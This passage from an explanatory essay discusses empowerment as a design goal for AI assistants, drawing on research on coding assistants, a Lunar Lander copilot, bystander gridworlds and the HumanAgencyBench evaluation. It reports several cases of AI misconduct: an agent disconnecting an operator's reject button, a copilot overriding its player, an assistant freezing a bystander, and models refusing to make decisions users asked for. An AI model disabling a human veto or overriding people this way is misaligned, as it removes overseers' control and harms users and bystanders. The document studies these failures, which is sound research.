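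The difference between the two measures matters when an operator's veto might not work. In the earlier example, the agent disconnected the reject button whenever it expected a rejection, but the engineer happened to approve every step. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit if both buttons work and 0 if they lead to the same result, so measuring it would reveal a disconnected button even if she never pressed it. Effective empowerment is 0 in both cases, because the approvals of someone who always approves provide no information. More generally, effective empowerment treats a perfectly predictable choice as no influence. That would be a mistake in List's case, because he still decides what to drink even though his friends can predict it.

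### An assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turned this feature into a method for training coding assistants. They reason that a programmer has little influence while she types something anyone could have predicted, so the assistant should write that part and then stop when she has a real decision to make. They use a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of code that programmers wrote in the past, then train the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

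Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their combined probability is 0.95 after the first token, 0.86 after the second, 0.77 after the third and 0.23 after the fourth. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. An assistant may therefore be more useful if it does less, though the study was small and measured preference and convenience more than control.

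The method doesn't need to predict the programmer's goals, but it relies heavily on predicting what people will write. This works well if predictable code is also unimportant, but sometimes it isn't. For example, if most programmers would write a line that deletes backups after 30 days, the assistant would fill it in, even for a programmer whose company has to keep backups for seven years. An assistant that stopped before any irreversible step, however predictable, would protect her better in this case. And if the assistant writes all the routine code, she may get out of practice, as operators of automated plants did.

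### When more options are worse

People often have good reasons to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. Du and colleagues' copilot in Lunar Lander made a similar mistake when they gave empowerment too much weight. It overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can still go anywhere until it lands.

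The engineer's most valuable options may also be few. A password that lets her wipe every server with one command increases the number of outcomes she can bring about, but she might sensibly ask the agent to take it away. A measure that only counts distinguishable outcomes would assign her a great deal of freedom for having a thousand ways to ruin the servers. Joseph Raz's account of autonomy is more plausible here because it requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one.

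Designers could fix this by giving more weight to outcomes the operator cares about, but the system would then have to predict her goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. An assistant might act on a goal when it has good evidence that the operator has that goal, and otherwise keep her options open.

Empowering one person can also take options from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her staff can't find anywhere to meet. They simulated an assistant that helped one person in a small grid while a bystander pursued her own goals. They recorded how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 layouts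 in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm her would produce a fall in about half the layouts, so most of these figures are weak evidence of a general tendency. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. The researchers suspect that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

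When an assistant was trained to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where she had previously lost, but the user did worse at reaching her own goals. An agent that serves one engineer on a team would face the same trade-off between her and her colleagues, and the definition of empowerment does not determine how much the colleagues should count.

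### Testing whether assistants support agency

Researchers can test how existing assistants behave, whatever the assistants' designers intended. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support a person's agency, and tested 25 language models on them. For each kind, they used 500 messages that GPT-4.1 wrote as imaginary users. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each reply out of 10, taking off points for each fault. For example, a reply lost 7 points if it gave the answer to a student who had asked for guidance without the answer.

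| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to a user who asks the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Helps a student to work out the answer | 33.5% |
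| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial information that is missing | 24.2% |

In two of these tests, a model can score high only by refusing what the user asks for. A user who asks an assistant to decide whether she should quit her job intends it to decide, but the assistant scores higher if it leaves the decision to her. Models from xAI scored lowest on these two tests and did well on the other four, which Sturgeon and colleagues say tend to be compatible with following instructions. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, and scored 59.5% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest for accepting unusual values, at 25.1%.

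If the benchmark's standards are right, following a user's intentions can conflict with supporting her agency, even in a single message. But the standards are disputable. A person who has thought about a job for weeks and wants someone else to decide has made a choice of her own, and an assistant that refuses for the sake of her agency overrides that choice. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about such cases and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

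The human raters also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the 468 people who rated some of the replies agreed with one another's mean scores at 0.32 on average. The o3 grades agreed with the human average at 0.58. This suggests that the model was a reasonable stand-in for a typical rater, but not that typical raters know what supports agency.

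Newer models didn't consistently do better. Twelve of the older ones almost never asked a clarifying question and scored under 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored above 60%. But Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the scores may not describe the assistants people use now.

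Each test also consists of one message and one reply, whereas Mitelut and colleagues worry about what happens over thousands of recommendations. An assistant could leave every important decision to its user and still narrow the options she thinks of. To detect that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to work without the assistant's recommendations, follow everyone for months, and compare which options each group still considered and could still carry out.
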